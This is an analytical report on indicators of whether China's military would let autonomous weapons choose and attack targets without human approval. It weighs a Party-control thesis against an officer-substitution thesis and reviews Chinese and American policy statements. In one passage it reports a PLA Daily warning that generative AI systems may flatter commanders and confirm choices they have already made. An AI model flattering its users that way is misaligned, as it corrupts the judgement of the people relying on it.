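# Indicators of the Chinese military's willingness to let machines make lethal decisions

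## What it means to delegate a lethal decision, and who commands the PLA

The People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, answers to the Chinese Communist Party. Its leaders want artificial intelligence in both its weapons and its headquarters, but analysts disagree about how far they would let it make lethal decisions. Some expect a Party that prizes control to keep those decisions with people, while others expect a leadership that distrusts its officers to prefer machines. To identify what an outsider could observe that would show whether the PLA is willing to let machines decide to kill, one needs a definition precise enough to recognise a machine making that decision, and some knowledge of the people who make it now.

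### What counts as delegation

A military delegates a lethal decision when it lets a machine select a target and use force on it without a person approving that attack. This definition applies regardless of how sophisticated the machine is or whether it uses artificial intelligence. The Israeli Harpy drone could detect, attack and destroy enemy radars by itself in the early 1990s, and Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* argues that it already met the American definition of an autonomous weapon.

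That definition, quoted in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023), covers any weapon that, once activated, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a December draft from a United Nations group of government experts, similarly describes a system that can "identify, select, and engage a target, without intervention by a human operator". The International Committee of the Red Cross's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) calls a later draft of the definition workable, although the ICRC wants stricter rules than the group proposed. The experts adopted their final report by consensus on 4 September 2026. China welcomed the report, according to the transcript of a preparatory meeting for the United Nations'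 *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*.

Shortly before the adoption, the chair explained how the group understood its wording, according to an automatic United Nations transcript. The chair said the definition depends on what a system can do, regardless of what its designers intended. The chair also distinguished between a group of targets that people have selected, such as one particular formation, and a class of targets from which the weapon itself selects. The definition covers weapons that select targets from within a class.

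Diplomats can use the capability test to determine which weapons a rule would cover. The test is less helpful for judging willingness, because a military can own a drone that can choose its own targets and still require a person to approve every attack. Evidence of willingness has to be about how the weapon is used, meaning the orders crews receive and how they set the weapon.

### One attack in six steps

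Militaries break an attack on a moving or unexpected target into steps. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting* lists six: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. The scheme is American, but any force has to do the same work to hit a moving target. Suppose a PLA unit sends an armed drone against an enemy destroyer in a wide stretch of sea.

To find the ship, the drone's radar picks up a contact and software flags it as a possible warship. To fix it, the drone turns its cameras and other sensors on the contact, compares what they record with a library of known ships, and works out its position accurately enough to shoot at it. Tracking means following the contact as it moves; if the drone loses it, the drone must fix or even find it again. In the target step, a person or a machine chooses the weapon and the moment, checks the rules of engagement, the list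 of forbidden targets and the danger to civilians, and obtains approval to attack. Engaging begins with a last confirmation that the ship is hostile and an order to the operator, and ends with the strike. Assessment compares the damage with what the commander wanted and may lead to a second attack.

A machine can find, fix, track and assess without making the lethal decision. It can also do most of the target step, since matching weapons to ships and estimating the risk to nearby vessels are calculations, and it can fly the drone into the hull. The lethal decision is the approval of the attack. An officer who looks at the image, judges that it shows the enemy destroyer and authorises an attack on it has made that decision, even if software did everything else. If the PLA removes that approval and changes nothing else, it has delegated the decision, though the attack would look the same in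 satellite images.

American doctrine lets a headquarters authorize an aircrew in advance to attack, along with criteria that the crew must see met before releasing a weapon. A person still applies those criteria to a particular ship. If the unit instead loads the same criteria into a drone and tells it to sink any warship inside a set area, the machine applies them, and the drone counts as autonomous under the chair's distinction between a group and a class.

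The boundary can also shift during a mission. Just Security describes a hypothetical brigade that sends a swarm of drones against a tank formation, which scatters before the swarm arrives. The American rules are unclear on whether the drones may then hunt for individual tanks believed to have belonged to the formation. The same problem would arise if a flotilla scattered.

Warships are among the easier targets to delegate to a machine. The ICRC classes them, along with tanks, missiles and military radars, as military by nature. A bus that carried soldiers in the morning may be a civilian vehicle again by the time a weapon arrives, but the risk of that kind of error is much lower with a warship. Proof that the PLA lets a drone choose among warships would therefore be weak evidence that it would let one choose among people.

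### In, on and out of the loop

Writers on the subject sort weapons by the human's place in the decision "loop". With a human in the loop, a person must approve each attack. With a human on the loop, the weapon attacks by itself, but a person watches and can stop an attack under way. With a human out of the loop, nobody is involved once the weapon is active. The drone and the destroyer can fit any of these categories, depending on the orders.

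| What the unit orders | Human's place | Has it delegated the lethal decision? |
|---|---|---|
| The drone shows the operator a ship and waits for approval to attack it | In the loop | No |
| The operator approves an attack on that ship; the link then fails and the drone completes the attack on the same ship | In the loop | No |
| The drone chooses a warship and attacks unless the operator cancels in time | On the loop | Yes |
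| The drone chooses a warship and attacks with no link to anyone | Out of the loop | Yes |

Jamming makes the second and fourth rows hard for an outside observer to tell apart, since in both a drone without a radio link hits a ship. An older wording of the Department of Defense directive prohibited a semi-autonomous weapon that had lost contact from selecting targets that no operator had chosen. Whether a similar rule applies to a PLA drone depends on its software.

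The same older directive also allowed supervised weapons, with a human on the loop, to select and engage targets other than people when defending bases and crewed vehicles against attacks too fast or too numerous for a human to handle. A PLA ship that shot down incoming missiles this way would be delegating, by the definition used here, but in a way that American policy expressly permitted. An attack on a crewed ship that no person had approved would be much stronger evidence that the PLA is willing to let machines make lethal decisions.

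The same drone can fit more than one category of human control. The American company Anduril has marketed its Altius drone as able to run a whole mission while an operator supervises "on the loop". But Anduril's chief executive said in 2023 that the operator still makes the final decision on whether to attack, which puts the human "in the loop". Just Security concludes that the choice to let a weapon act matters as much as its technical capacity.

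The word "autonomous" is therefore weak evidence by itself. It may refer to navigation, take-off and landing, keeping formation, or following a target that a person has chosen. Kania (2020), in *“AI Weapons” in Chinese Military Innovation*, reports that the designer of the GJ-1, an armed drone of the PLA Air Force, called it "highly intelligent" and able to land autonomously when it meets unexpected conditions. That ability does not involve choosing whom to kill. Chinese texts also use "unmanned", "autonomous" and "intelligentized" without a fixed boundary between the terms, and companies everywhere tend to choose terms that help them win contracts.

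### Software that advises and weapons that strike

Much of the PLA's interest in artificial intelligence concerns software that does not fire weapons, such as decision-support systems, which analyse information and propose options to a commander. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) reviews thousands of PLA requests for bids from 2023 and 2024, and finds that some sought decision-support systems, including ones to help choose targets. Buying such a system does not delegate a lethal decision under the definition above, because a person still approves the attack.

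The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2021) describes SAGE, an American air defence network of the late 1950s that automatically turned radar reports into tracks and showed its operators which defences could reach an intruder. The operators then gave the order. SAGE could later send updates to the shooters with no person in between, which shows that a system can lose a human step without anyone rebuilding it as a weapon.

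A person who approves every proposal may still decide very little. If software proposes forty targets in an hour, a staff officer has ninety seconds for each and sees only the evidence the software displays. If the officer also has no second source and rejects nothing, the approval is a formality, and the real selection took place in the find and fix steps, when the software filtered the contacts. The GGE on LAWS draft called for states to guard against automation bias, the habit of trusting a machine's output over one's own judgement.

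A human can approve every attack both in a headquarters where officers weigh each of the software's proposals and in one where they accept them almost automatically. To tell the two apart, an observer would want to know how long officers take, what else they can consult, how often they refuse a proposal, and what happens to those who do. Decision-support software still differs from a weapon that engages by itself, because an officer with time and doubts can refuse. But heavy use of such software could move much of the judgement to machines while the PLA still truthfully said it kept a human in the loop.

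### Who gives the orders

The Party commands the PLA through the Central Military Commission, which Xi Jinping chairs. China's constitution gives the chairman overall responsibility for the commission's work, so the other members are not his equals. At the end of 2024, the commission also had posts for two vice chairmen and three other members, the heads of the joint staff, political work and discipline inspection, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *Assessment of PLA Leaders at the End of 2024*. Xi has since removed several of the officers who held those posts.

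Below the commission, five theatre commands (Eastern, Southern, Western, Northern and Central) direct operations. Xi's 2015 reforms took the army, navy, air force and rocket force out of the operational chain and left them mainly to plan, train and equip, as the Asia Society's *Decoding Chinese Politics* explains. The service that acquires a drone and trains its crew therefore does not order it into battle, so a feature the navy wants does not necessarily show what a theatre commander would allow.

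In each unit, a commander and a political officer hold equal authority. The commander runs tactics and operations, and the political officer looks after loyalty, discipline and morale. The political officer is called a commissar in a brigade or group army and an instructor in a battalion or company. A US Army paper, *PLA Army Political Officer System Presents Vulnerabilities* (2025), describes how the two work together. Major decisions go to a vote of the unit's Party committee, where the political officer is secretary and the commander is deputy secretary. Staff officers draft a plan, the committee reviews it, the political officer gives the Party's approval, and the commander gives final approval. The political officer also reports on the commander's loyalty to the political officer one level up, through a separate chain.

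A committee does not have time to vote on attacking a ship that will be out of range in five minutes. According to the same paper, either officer may act alone in an emergency, but the committee later reviews the decision. Accounts differ on how much the committee's role shrinks in war. Air University's *PLA Organization and Command Culture* describes the committee as the main source of decisions even in combat, and a commander who acts alone must justify it afterwards. Li Nan writes that in crisis and war the commander may command as circumstances require without consulting the committee. On either account, the officer who approves the attack on the destroyer does not have to wait for a vote.

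The disagreement matters more after the decision. If the committee reviews urgent decisions, it needs someone who can explain why that ship was attacked at that time. An officer who ordered the attack can do that, but if a drone chose the target itself, the explanation would have to come from whoever set its limits and sent it out. Public accounts of the committee system do not describe how the Party would judge that person.

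### Intelligentized warfare and the limits of the evidence

Chinese documents discuss these technologies under the term intelligentized warfare, which the PLA uses for war in which artificial intelligence is central to weapons and command. In Chinese military thinking, it follows two earlier stages, mechanization (engines and armour) and informatization (digital networks linking forces). Xi called for faster "military intelligentization" at the 2017 Party congress, and the 2019 defence white paper described intelligentized warfare as approaching. The concept covers supply robots, missile guidance and staff software as well as weapons that might choose targets, so an officer's support for it does not indicate who he thinks should approve an attack.

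The PLA has published no policy that settles whether a machine may make a lethal decision. In 2020, Kania knew of no Chinese counterpart to the American directive and found that the Central Military Commission had released no formal strategy for military artificial intelligence. The rules of engagement that would govern when a drone crew may attack are secret, and so are the settings that control what the drone does when its link fails. Looking at the hardware helps little, since nobody can tell how autonomous a drone is from its shape.

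Even a drone's use in battle may not show whether a person or the machine chose the targets. A 2021 United Nations report described Turkish Kargu-2 drones in Libya that hunted supply convoys and retreating fighters with no data link to an operator. Some analysts concluded that the drones had chosen their own targets, but the manufacturer disputes this and says a human operator is meant to carry out such strikes. Outsiders could not agree about a drone that had been used in combat and investigated by the UN, so they will rarely be able to tell from a parade or a trade fair whether a PLA drone chooses its own targets.

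That leaves indirect evidence: official statements, military writings, rules on what officers may do, procurement notices, reports of exercises, and weapons in service or on sale. People produce this material to bargain, sell, train troops or advance their careers. Kania also warns that disclosing a capability may be a way to signal to rivals or to mislead.

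## Two explanations and what each predicts

Indirect evidence of this kind can fit almost any view of the PLA unless an analyst states beforehand what each view predicts. The control thesis holds that the PLA is reluctant to delegate lethal decisions to machines because the Party demands control. The substitution thesis holds that leaders who distrust their officers' skill or loyalty will push to replace them with machines. Both theses assume that the Party tightly controls its officers, but they differ over whether it would see a machine as another thing to restrain or as a way to restrain the officers.

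### The control thesis

Metcalf (2022), in *The PRC considers military AI ethics*, describes the PLA's main difficulty with military AI as "squaring the circle". The PLA wants the benefits of autonomous weapons, while the Party demands absolute control of the PLA. The operator of such a weapon at some point hands control to the software, and Metcalf writes that current PLA doctrine does not accept this.

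Metcalf cites no doctrinal text for that statement, and notes in the same article that the PLA has published no official policy on the ethics of military AI. The Chinese military writers Metcalf surveys do not mention the Party when they discuss the subject, perhaps because they take its role for granted. The link between Party control and reluctance is therefore Metcalf's own inference from how the Party runs the PLA. The inference may well be right, but supporting it requires an argument about motives.

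Metcalf's forecast is also milder than the thesis. In the near term, Metcalf expects the PLA to use AI to improve its existing weapons and to hold back from fully autonomous ones. But Metcalf has no doubt that the PLA is researching fully autonomous weapons, and would be surprised if it did not field them once it was satisfied that it had solved the control problem. This forecast is hard to refute because either restraint or deployment can be explained by whether the PLA has solved that problem. Testing it would require saying in advance what would count as a solution, such as a stop command that works under jamming.

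Speaking to Peck in *Killer Robots Using AI Could Transform Warfare. And China Might Hate That*, Kania asked whether the PLA would be more or less inclined to trust machine intelligence than human intelligence. She leaned towards the control thesis, arguing that PLA command culture prizes centralized control and that a military reluctant to give people more autonomy will be even more reluctant to give it to machines.

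One objection to the control thesis is that the Party may see a machine running rules written in Beijing as giving it more control. A captain might defect or reinterpret orders to protect his career, but a drone ordered to attack warships in a defined area would do neither. If control means that distant forces do what Beijing decided, the Party should welcome such machines, so the control thesis needs a reason why the Party would see them as a loss of control.

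Kania's reason is that complex software can be unpredictable, so the PLA would still have a problem of control even if it came to trust machines more than people. Officials writing rules in Beijing will not foresee every situation, and software that learned to recognise ships from images does not follow written rules. Peck recounts a small civilian precedent in which two Chinese chatbots answered "no" when users asked whether they loved the Communist Party. The government took the chatbots down, but nobody could remotely shut down a drone that had flown out of radio range.

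Another possible reason is that the Party can't control a machine the way it controls officers, through promotion, dismissal, prison and the committee that reviews their decisions afterwards. The Party might also worry about escalation. An attack on an American destroyer could start a war, and Xi would presumably want to choose when that happens. A weapon that attacks when its criteria are met takes that choice away from him, even if it applies them perfectly.

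Each reason the Party might want control leads to a different forecast, so saying only that it wants control doesn't predict what it will do. If unpredictability is the obstacle, better testing should reduce the PLA's reluctance, as Metcalf expects. If the Party cares most about having someone to punish, the reluctance should last however good the software becomes. If the Party fears escalation, it might hold machines back until a war starts and then let them fire freely.

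### The substitution thesis

Drawing on PLA procurement requests, *China's AI Arsenal* (Bresnick, Probasco and McFaul, 2026) argues that China's leaders do not trust the PLA's chain of command and worry that a fast-moving war would overwhelm it. It says the PLA may be tempted to use decision-support systems as alternatives to its "weak, inexperienced officer corps". *AI and the PLA's New Revolution in Military Affairs* (Nouwens, 2025) raises a different motive, which is that the leadership could seek AI-enabled command and control to overcome potential disloyalty if corruption persists in the PLA's high ranks.

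These claims are cautious ("may be tempted", "could seek"), and Nouwens places AI-enabled command far in the future. They also concern decision-support software in headquarters, so the PLA could do everything they describe without delegating a single lethal decision. They would support predicting a drone that picks its own ships only if leaders who doubt an officer's judgement also decide they would rather do without the officer's approval. That is plausible, because leaders have little reason to value the approval of someone they think incompetent, but it goes beyond the original claims.

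Some analysts would object to drawing the line there. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that software should itself count as a weapon system if it fuses sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike. The proposal makes sense for software that makes those decisions, but it would not turn a planning tool that officers can ignore into an autonomous weapon.

Lim (2026), in *China’s Military Says AI Can’t Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*, connects the thesis to Xi's purges. In January 2026 the defence ministry announced investigations of Zhang Youxia, a vice chairman of the Central Military Commission, and Liu Zhenli, its chief of joint staff. Lim describes them as the last two top PLA leaders with substantial operational experience. Their removal left the seven-member commission with only Xi and a vice chairman who made his career in discipline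 inspection. Lim thinks the purges reflect distrust of commanders, and the spending on AI reflects a hope that machines will make up for what the purges removed.

The timing fits this explanation only loosely. Xi called for faster intelligentization in 2017, more than eight years before the removal of Zhang and Liu, which therefore cannot have started the programme but may have given it a new purpose. Lim also doubts that substitution would work and finds almost no support for it in the PLA's newspaper.

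The thesis also has a gap in its logic. People write the software, label the training images, load the library of enemy ships and maintain the drone, so a leadership that replaces an officer with a machine has to trust all of them instead. One possible reason to do so is that they work in peacetime, in buildings that inspectors can visit, and the Party can test what they make thousands of times before a war. An officer's loyalty may not get a real test until combat.

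But mistakes and sabotage in software can also affect more weapons than a disloyal captain, who can misuse only one ship. A disloyal programmer might disable every drone of a type with one update. And leaders who suspect their generals of corruption have little reason to assume that their contractors are less corrupt.

Lim argues that officers who have watched their superiors disappear will report what the leadership wants to hear. Decision-support software that draws on readiness reports, logistics records and personnel files will therefore take in false information. Software that learns mainly from sensors, such as a program that recognises ships, is much less exposed to this problem. If Lim is right, substitution would work less well in headquarters, where Nouwens and Bresnick and colleagues expect it, than in the weapons themselves.

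Generative AI could make things worse. A PLA Daily article, reported by the South China Morning Post, warned that such systems may flatter their users and confirm choices they have already made. A leader who adopted one to avoid flattery from staff officers might get the same flattery from the system.

### Doubts about skill and doubts about loyalty

A leadership that thinks its officers are inexperienced will buy different things from one that thinks they might betray it.

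A leadership worried that its inexperienced officers need help would buy planning software, simulators and programs that recommend targets, and would distribute them among junior and middle-ranking commanders. It would want the software to show the reasons for its output so that officers could learn from it. Nouwens reports that AI-enabled simulation is meant partly to train forces that have never fought, which fits this motive well. The leadership should also need these tools less as its officers improve.

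The same tools make a disloyal officer more dangerous. A leadership worried about loyalty would want locks that only a higher headquarters can open, records that the unit cannot edit, and weapons that receive their targets from above without going through the local command post.

In the example of the drone and the enemy destroyer, if the leadership doubts the operator's skill, the console might show a recommended target, an estimate of the software's confidence and a cancel button. If it doubts the operator's loyalty, the cancel button might work only with a code from the theatre command, or be located in the theatre command's building. We could tell these motives apart from a procurement notice that specified who can cancel an attack, but not from one that asked only for "intelligent targeting".

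Doubts about officers' skill justify removing human approval altogether only where the machine does the job better than an officer would, while doubts about their loyalty could justify it even where the machine does worse. A leadership may prefer a less capable weapon to one that might be used against it.

In practice the two explanations will overlap, because a purge over loyalty can create a shortage of skill. When Xi removes experienced commanders, for whatever reason, less experienced ones replace them. Lim considers the reasons for the fall of Zhang and Liu uncertain.

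### Comparing officers with machines

Both theses are about officers as well as machines, so it helps to look at officers and machines together. Discretion here means the range of decisions that an officer may make, or a machine may carry out, without anyone else's approval.

| | Machines gain discretion | Machines do not gain discretion |
|---|---|---|
| Officers gain discretion | Favours neither thesis. The PLA is loosening control in general, perhaps because links fail or battles move too fast. | Counts against substitution. Fits a control thesis that rests on punishment, but fits Kania's argument badly. |
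| Officers do not gain discretion | Favours substitution. The PLA lets machines do what it will not let officers do. | Favours control, though immature technology would produce the same result. |

The lower left cell is the most revealing, because neither a general loosening nor a general tightening would produce it. The upper right cell shows why the reason for the control thesis matters. If the Party wants someone to punish, it might well give captains more freedom and drones none. Kania argues that a military without trust will be wary of autonomy in people and even warier of it in machines, which would predict little freedom for either.

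The comparison between machines and commanders only works if both face the same kind of decision. For example, the PLA might let an air-defence gun fire automatically at incoming missiles but forbid a brigade commander to change the route of an advance. Those rules govern unrelated decisions, so they don't belong in the lower left cell even though they appear to fit it. A more useful comparison would be between what a drone and a ship's captain may do when each has lost contact with headquarters and finds the same unidentified warship.

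### Both theses can be true at once

The PLA's leaders may want different things at different levels of command. Suppose only Xi can authorise the PLA to fire on American ships. Once he does, the Eastern Theatre Command marks out an area of sea and launches drones that choose which warships to attack inside it. The captain of a nearby Chinese destroyer can neither launch the drones nor call them back.

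Under this arrangement, central control has grown and the captain has less discretion. The control thesis describes the top of the arrangement well, since no machine takes part in the decision to fight. The substitution thesis describes the bottom, where a machine decides which ship to sink, a choice the captain might otherwise have made.

Conversely, a leadership that fears its generals could install software in the theatre headquarters to check their plans or bypass them, while still requiring a drone crew to approve every attack. Nouwens's argument concerns corruption in the high ranks, so it fits this arrangement better.

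An official promise that humans will decide on war and peace is therefore weak evidence about whether a human or a machine selects a particular ship as a target. A drone that selects ships also doesn't prove that the leadership would let software plan a campaign. Analysts have to say which level of decision they mean before they look at the evidence. Otherwise they can assign every observation to whichever thesis fits it, and no evidence could count against the two theses together.

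### How much an observation is worth

An observation can fit a thesis perfectly and still be useless, because it fits the other thesis just as well. What counts is its diagnostic value, meaning how much more likely it is under one thesis than under the other. The usual measure is the likelihood ratio:

likelihood ratio = chance of the observation if substitution is true ÷ chance of the observation if control is true

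A ratio above 1 favours substitution and a ratio below 1 favours control. An analyst updates by multiplying the odds held before the observation by the ratio. The numbers below are invented to show the method.

| Observation | Chance if control is true | Chance if substitution is true | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| An official states that humans will keep control of weapons | 95% | 90% | 0.95, or about 1.06 to 1 for control |
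| A PLA rule lets a weapon choose and attack a ship after losing its link, where a local officer who has lost contact may not | 2% | 20% | 10, or 10 to 1 for substitution |

A leadership that really insisted on human control would almost certainly say so, but one that was replacing its officers with machines would probably say the same, because the statement is easy to make, reassures foreign governments and avoids a quarrel with the officers. An analyst who gave the control thesis a 50% chance before hearing the statement would raise that to about 51%.

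The rule about lost links is unlikely to turn up under either thesis, partly because the PLA keeps such rules secret. Finding it would raise the same analyst's confidence in substitution from 50% to about 91%. Adding the official statement would lower that only to about 90%.

Not finding the rule is also evidence, but only weak evidence for control. On these numbers, an analyst would fail to find it 98% of the time if control were true and 80% of the time if substitution were true. That ratio of about 1.2 to 1 would raise the probability of control from 50% to 55%.

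The rule would be much weaker evidence without its second half, which covers the captain. Jamming alone could lead the PLA to let a drone attack without a link. But jamming would also cut off the captain, so a military worried only about jamming would have the same reason to let the captain attack.

Even a hundred PLA Daily articles promising human control would be weak evidence for the control thesis. If each carried the ratio of 95 to 90 independently, the combined odds would be about 220 to 1 in its favor, which cannot be right when a single article is barely evidence.

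The articles are not independent evidence because, as Lim points out, nothing appears in the newspaper without institutional authorization. Once the editors have approved one article with this message, we should expect the next ninety-nine whichever thesis is true, so each has a likelihood ratio close to 1. Lim therefore treats the newspaper's many statements about human command as a record of the position the institution has committed itself to, and makes no claim about what officers privately believe.

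Writers outside the newspaper are not fully independent either. According to Metcalf, PLA researchers avoid recommending policy, because that is the Party's prerogative, and often summarise foreign scholars instead. An article that broke with the official line would be stronger evidence than many articles that repeated it.

The same caution applies to Western analysts. Bresnick, Probasco and McFaul also wrote the longer study of procurement requests, which draws on much the same material, and Lim takes the substitution thesis from them. All three sources therefore repeat one argument.

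### Causes that have nothing to do with the Party

Likelihood ratios compare only the explanations an analyst has thought of. Several ordinary military pressures could make the PLA more or less willing to use autonomous weapons, and they would apply equally under a different government.

Jamming is probably the strongest of these reasons. A drone that needs a person's approval can't attack once the enemy cuts its radio link, so any military that expects jamming has a reason to let its drones attack without approval. If this were the PLA's motive, we would expect its drones to request approval whenever the link worked. Jamming would not explain a drone that attacked without approval while its link was working.

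Speed matters most in defence. A ship under attack by many missiles may have seconds to respond, and a crew that had to approve every shot would lose. The need for speed explains why missile defences are automatic, but not why a drone with half an hour to watch a destroyer would attack without human approval.

A large swarm can find targets faster than a small team can check them. Suppose 200 drones each find one target within ten minutes, and a person needs 30 seconds to check each target. The checks take 100 minutes in total, so finishing them in ten requires ten operators working without a break. Bresnick and colleagues report that the PLA is developing swarms that can identify targets, track them and coordinate attacks. A commander who trusted the operators but had too few of them would still be tempted to let such a swarm choose its targets.

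Immature technology also discourages the PLA from delegating decisions to machines, and this effect is easy to mistake for Party control. Nouwens lists bias, unreliability and a lack of trustworthy data and talent among the obstacles to AI-enabled command, alongside political risk. Bresnick and colleagues note that the PLA lacks much of the data it needs to train military AI, such as classified images of foreign equipment and the electronic signatures of radars. FPRI, an American think tank, reported in 2025 that even the PLA Daily had questioned how well autonomous decision-making would cope with a changing battle.

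The PLA might keep people in charge because its software confuses destroyers with ferries, or because the Party orders it to, and the two cases would look the same from outside. To tell them apart, one would look for a system that the PLA considers reliable but still refuses to let act alone.

The last alternative cause is competition with the United States. Each side can justify its own weapons by pointing to the other's. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) orders faster adoption of military AI and says competitors use theirs "with little regard for appropriate human oversight". Bresnick and colleagues expect the two militaries' parallel experiments to lock them into a rapid cycle of technological change. If competition were the main cause, the PLA would probably loosen its rules soon after American announcements, whether or not Xi was purging officers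 at the time.

### The United States as a baseline

The American military is a useful comparison because it faces most of the same pressures but has no ruling party in its chain of command. If both militaries do something, Party rule is not needed to explain it.

The U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023) requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not require a person to approve each attack. Most autonomous weapons that would use lethal force need the approval of three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding, but the deputy secretary can waive this review for urgent military need.

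Some weapons are exempt from that review, including the supervised defences against fast or massed attacks that the older directive also allowed. The older directive barred a weapon that had lost communications from selecting new targets, a rule with no direct counterpart in the 2023 text. The 2023 text lists jamming as a cause of failure for designers to guard against, and requires a weapon to break off or ask for further instructions if it cannot complete an attack within the limits its commander intended.

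When the Pentagon released the directive, Michael Horowitz, the official in charge of the policy, told reporters that it "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system" (Breaking Defense). Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, notes that the phrase about appropriate human judgment has never had a clear definition. It is also unclear how the Pentagon applies the policy, since a spokesperson declined to comment when DefenseScoop (2023) asked about reviews of particular weapons. The United States keeps much less secret than the PLA does, but outsiders cannot check how often officials in either country approve autonomous weapons.

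The American baseline is also changing, so an analyst who compares the PLA of 2026 with the American rules of 2023 may find a difference that no longer exists. The White House memorandum, signed on 5 June 2026, gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and ordered annual reviews after that. Five days later, the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft law that would require that operators can supervise and stop autonomous weapons, and would ban the use of AI for any decision to launch a nuclear weapon. Liang explains that the draft also urged the Pentagon to make the most of autonomous weapons, and that its passage through Congress was still uncertain. In September, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring American drone operations together (Vincent, 2026, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*).

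Much of what the PLA does looks ordinary against this baseline. Bresnick and colleagues found requests for large numbers of small, cheap drones, much like the Pentagon's Replicator programme, and for networks that link sensors, headquarters and weapons across services, much like another American project. The PLA could buy the same drones as the Pentagon for a different reason, to sideline its officers, but it would be about as likely to buy them without that motive, so the purchase could not show which motive it had. The same applies to a Chinese statement that humans must exercise judgement, since the Pentagon's policy contains one too.

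A difference between Chinese and American practice would be more informative. If the PLA loaded criteria for an attack into a drone but would not trust its own crews to apply them, whereas American commanders may trust theirs, jamming, speed and swarm size would not explain the difference. Party rule could explain it, but so could inexperience. Bresnick and colleagues contrast the PLA, which has seen little combat, with the well-trained and experienced personnel whose judgement American policy relies on. Any government with an untested officer corps might make the same choice as the PLA.

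## Official statements on human control

Most of what China has said publicly about machines and lethal decisions comes from its diplomats at the United Nations talks on autonomous weapons in Geneva. The talks are held under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty with separate protocols on arms such as landmines and blinding lasers. The diplomats repeatedly say that people must control weapons. They have also defined the weapons they would ban, which reveals more about China's position than that general statement does.

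### What China has said since 2016

In December 2016, China said at the talks that it supported a binding protocol on lethal autonomous weapons. *China's Strategic Ambiguity and Shifting Approach to Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (Kania, 2018) recounts that China's April 2018 paper left out that support and described such weapons by five traits. Days later, the Chinese delegation announced that it wanted a protocol banning fully autonomous lethal weapons, and stressed that the ban should cover only their use. On the same day, the PLA Air Force released details of a contest for fully autonomous drone swarms.

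The two announcements are compatible, because a ban on use leaves a military free to develop, build and store the weapon. Such a ban would still have some value, because the weapons would kill nobody while they stayed in storage. But a force that already owned them could drop the ban on the first day of a war.

China's clearest general commitments are in the Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Position Paper of the People's Republic of China on Regulating Military Applications* (2021). It states that "relevant weapon systems must be under human control", that countries must make efforts to ensure that people can suspend them at any time, and that humans bear the final responsibility. The ministry addressed these statements to "countries" in general and did not mention the PLA. In *Chinese thinking on AI integration and interaction with nuclear command and control*, Su and Yuan (2023) observe that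 China calls for "responsible" military AI without defining it, and they doubt that China will propose any rule restricting the technology's development.

In papers from 2021 and 2022, China asked for a person to have the power to suspend an attack, which puts that person "on the loop". Neither paper asked for a person to approve each attack.

China submitted its *Working paper* (2025) to the CCW in the same month that the government published a white paper on arms control. The working paper added no new limit. In it, China called the CCW the most appropriate forum, asked for "substantive progress as soon as possible" and cited its 2021 paper, but did not use the words "human control".

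The defence ministry has spoken more strongly. On 11 March 2026 its spokesperson, Jiang Bin, said that all relevant weapon systems must be under human control and criticised "giving algorithms the power to determine life and death", according to Xinhua's *Human primacy must be upheld in military AI applications* (2026). Taken literally, that criticism covers any weapon that chooses whom to attack, but Jiang was answering a question about the American military's use of AI in Venezuela and Iran, and announced no rule for the PLA. Jiang also objected to letting AI "excessively" affect decisions in war, which presumably means that some influence is acceptable.

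An earlier spokesperson, Wu Qian, had already used this wording when he offered to work with other countries to keep such weapons permanently under human control. Geopolitechs' *China's National Defense Ministry pledges to regulate military use of AI* reproduces his remarks.

After Xi met Donald Trump in Shenzhen in November 2026, China's account of the talks again called for keeping AI "always under human control", as Catherine Thorbecke reported in *The AI arms race has a new front*. The American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. According to Voice of America, no written statement released after the talks contained that agreement. Because the only source for it is Bessent, an analyst should not count it as a Chinese commitment.

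### The five traits

China's *Working paper on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2022) divides autonomous weapons into "unacceptable" ones, which states should prohibit, and "acceptable" ones, which they should regulate. It gives the unacceptable weapons the same five traits as the 2018 paper, almost word for word.

*Lethality* means a sufficient lethal payload and the means to deliver it. Almost any armed drone or missile has this trait, so the criterion excludes little beyond scouts and jammers.

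China defines *autonomy* as the absence of human intervention and control "during the entire process of executing a ...". If an operator corrects a weapon's course once and then leaves it alone, the weapon is arguably not autonomous under this definition, because a human intervened during the process. China also does not say when a task begins. If the task includes planning, the officer who chose the search area has intervened too, and hardly any weapon would count as autonomous.

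*Impossibility of termination* means that once the weapon has started, nobody can end the operation. Kania notes that a failsafe that shuts the weapon down after a malfunction would take it outside the definition. Engineers can add such a failsafe fairly cheaply, and China set no standard for how well it must work when an enemy jams the link.

*Indiscriminate killing* means the weapon kills and maims "regardless of conditions, scenarios and targets". A drone designed to distinguish warships from ferries does not fit this description, even if it often misidentifies them. The laws of war already forbid indiscriminate attacks, so a ban on weapons with this trait would add little to China's existing obligations.

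*Evolution* means that the weapon learns by itself from its surroundings and expands its abilities beyond what people expected. Software that engineers train in advance and lock before launch does not meet this definition, even if it chooses ships to attack for years.

Gerald Mako, in the Lieber Institute's *Human Oversight with Chinese Characteristics* (2026), reads the traits as cumulative, so that a weapon must have all five before China would ban it. The original text supports this reading, because it proposes a legal ban only on systems "with all of the five characteristics". The preceding paragraph is less clear. It says the characteristics of unacceptable weapons "should include but not limited to" the five, which could mean that a weapon needs still more traits to be unacceptable, or that China might accept other grounds later.

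China is offering to give up weapons that few militaries would want to buy. A weapon with all five characteristics would be of little use to a commander because it would kill without regard to the target, keep operating after any order to stop, and develop abilities that nobody had planned for.

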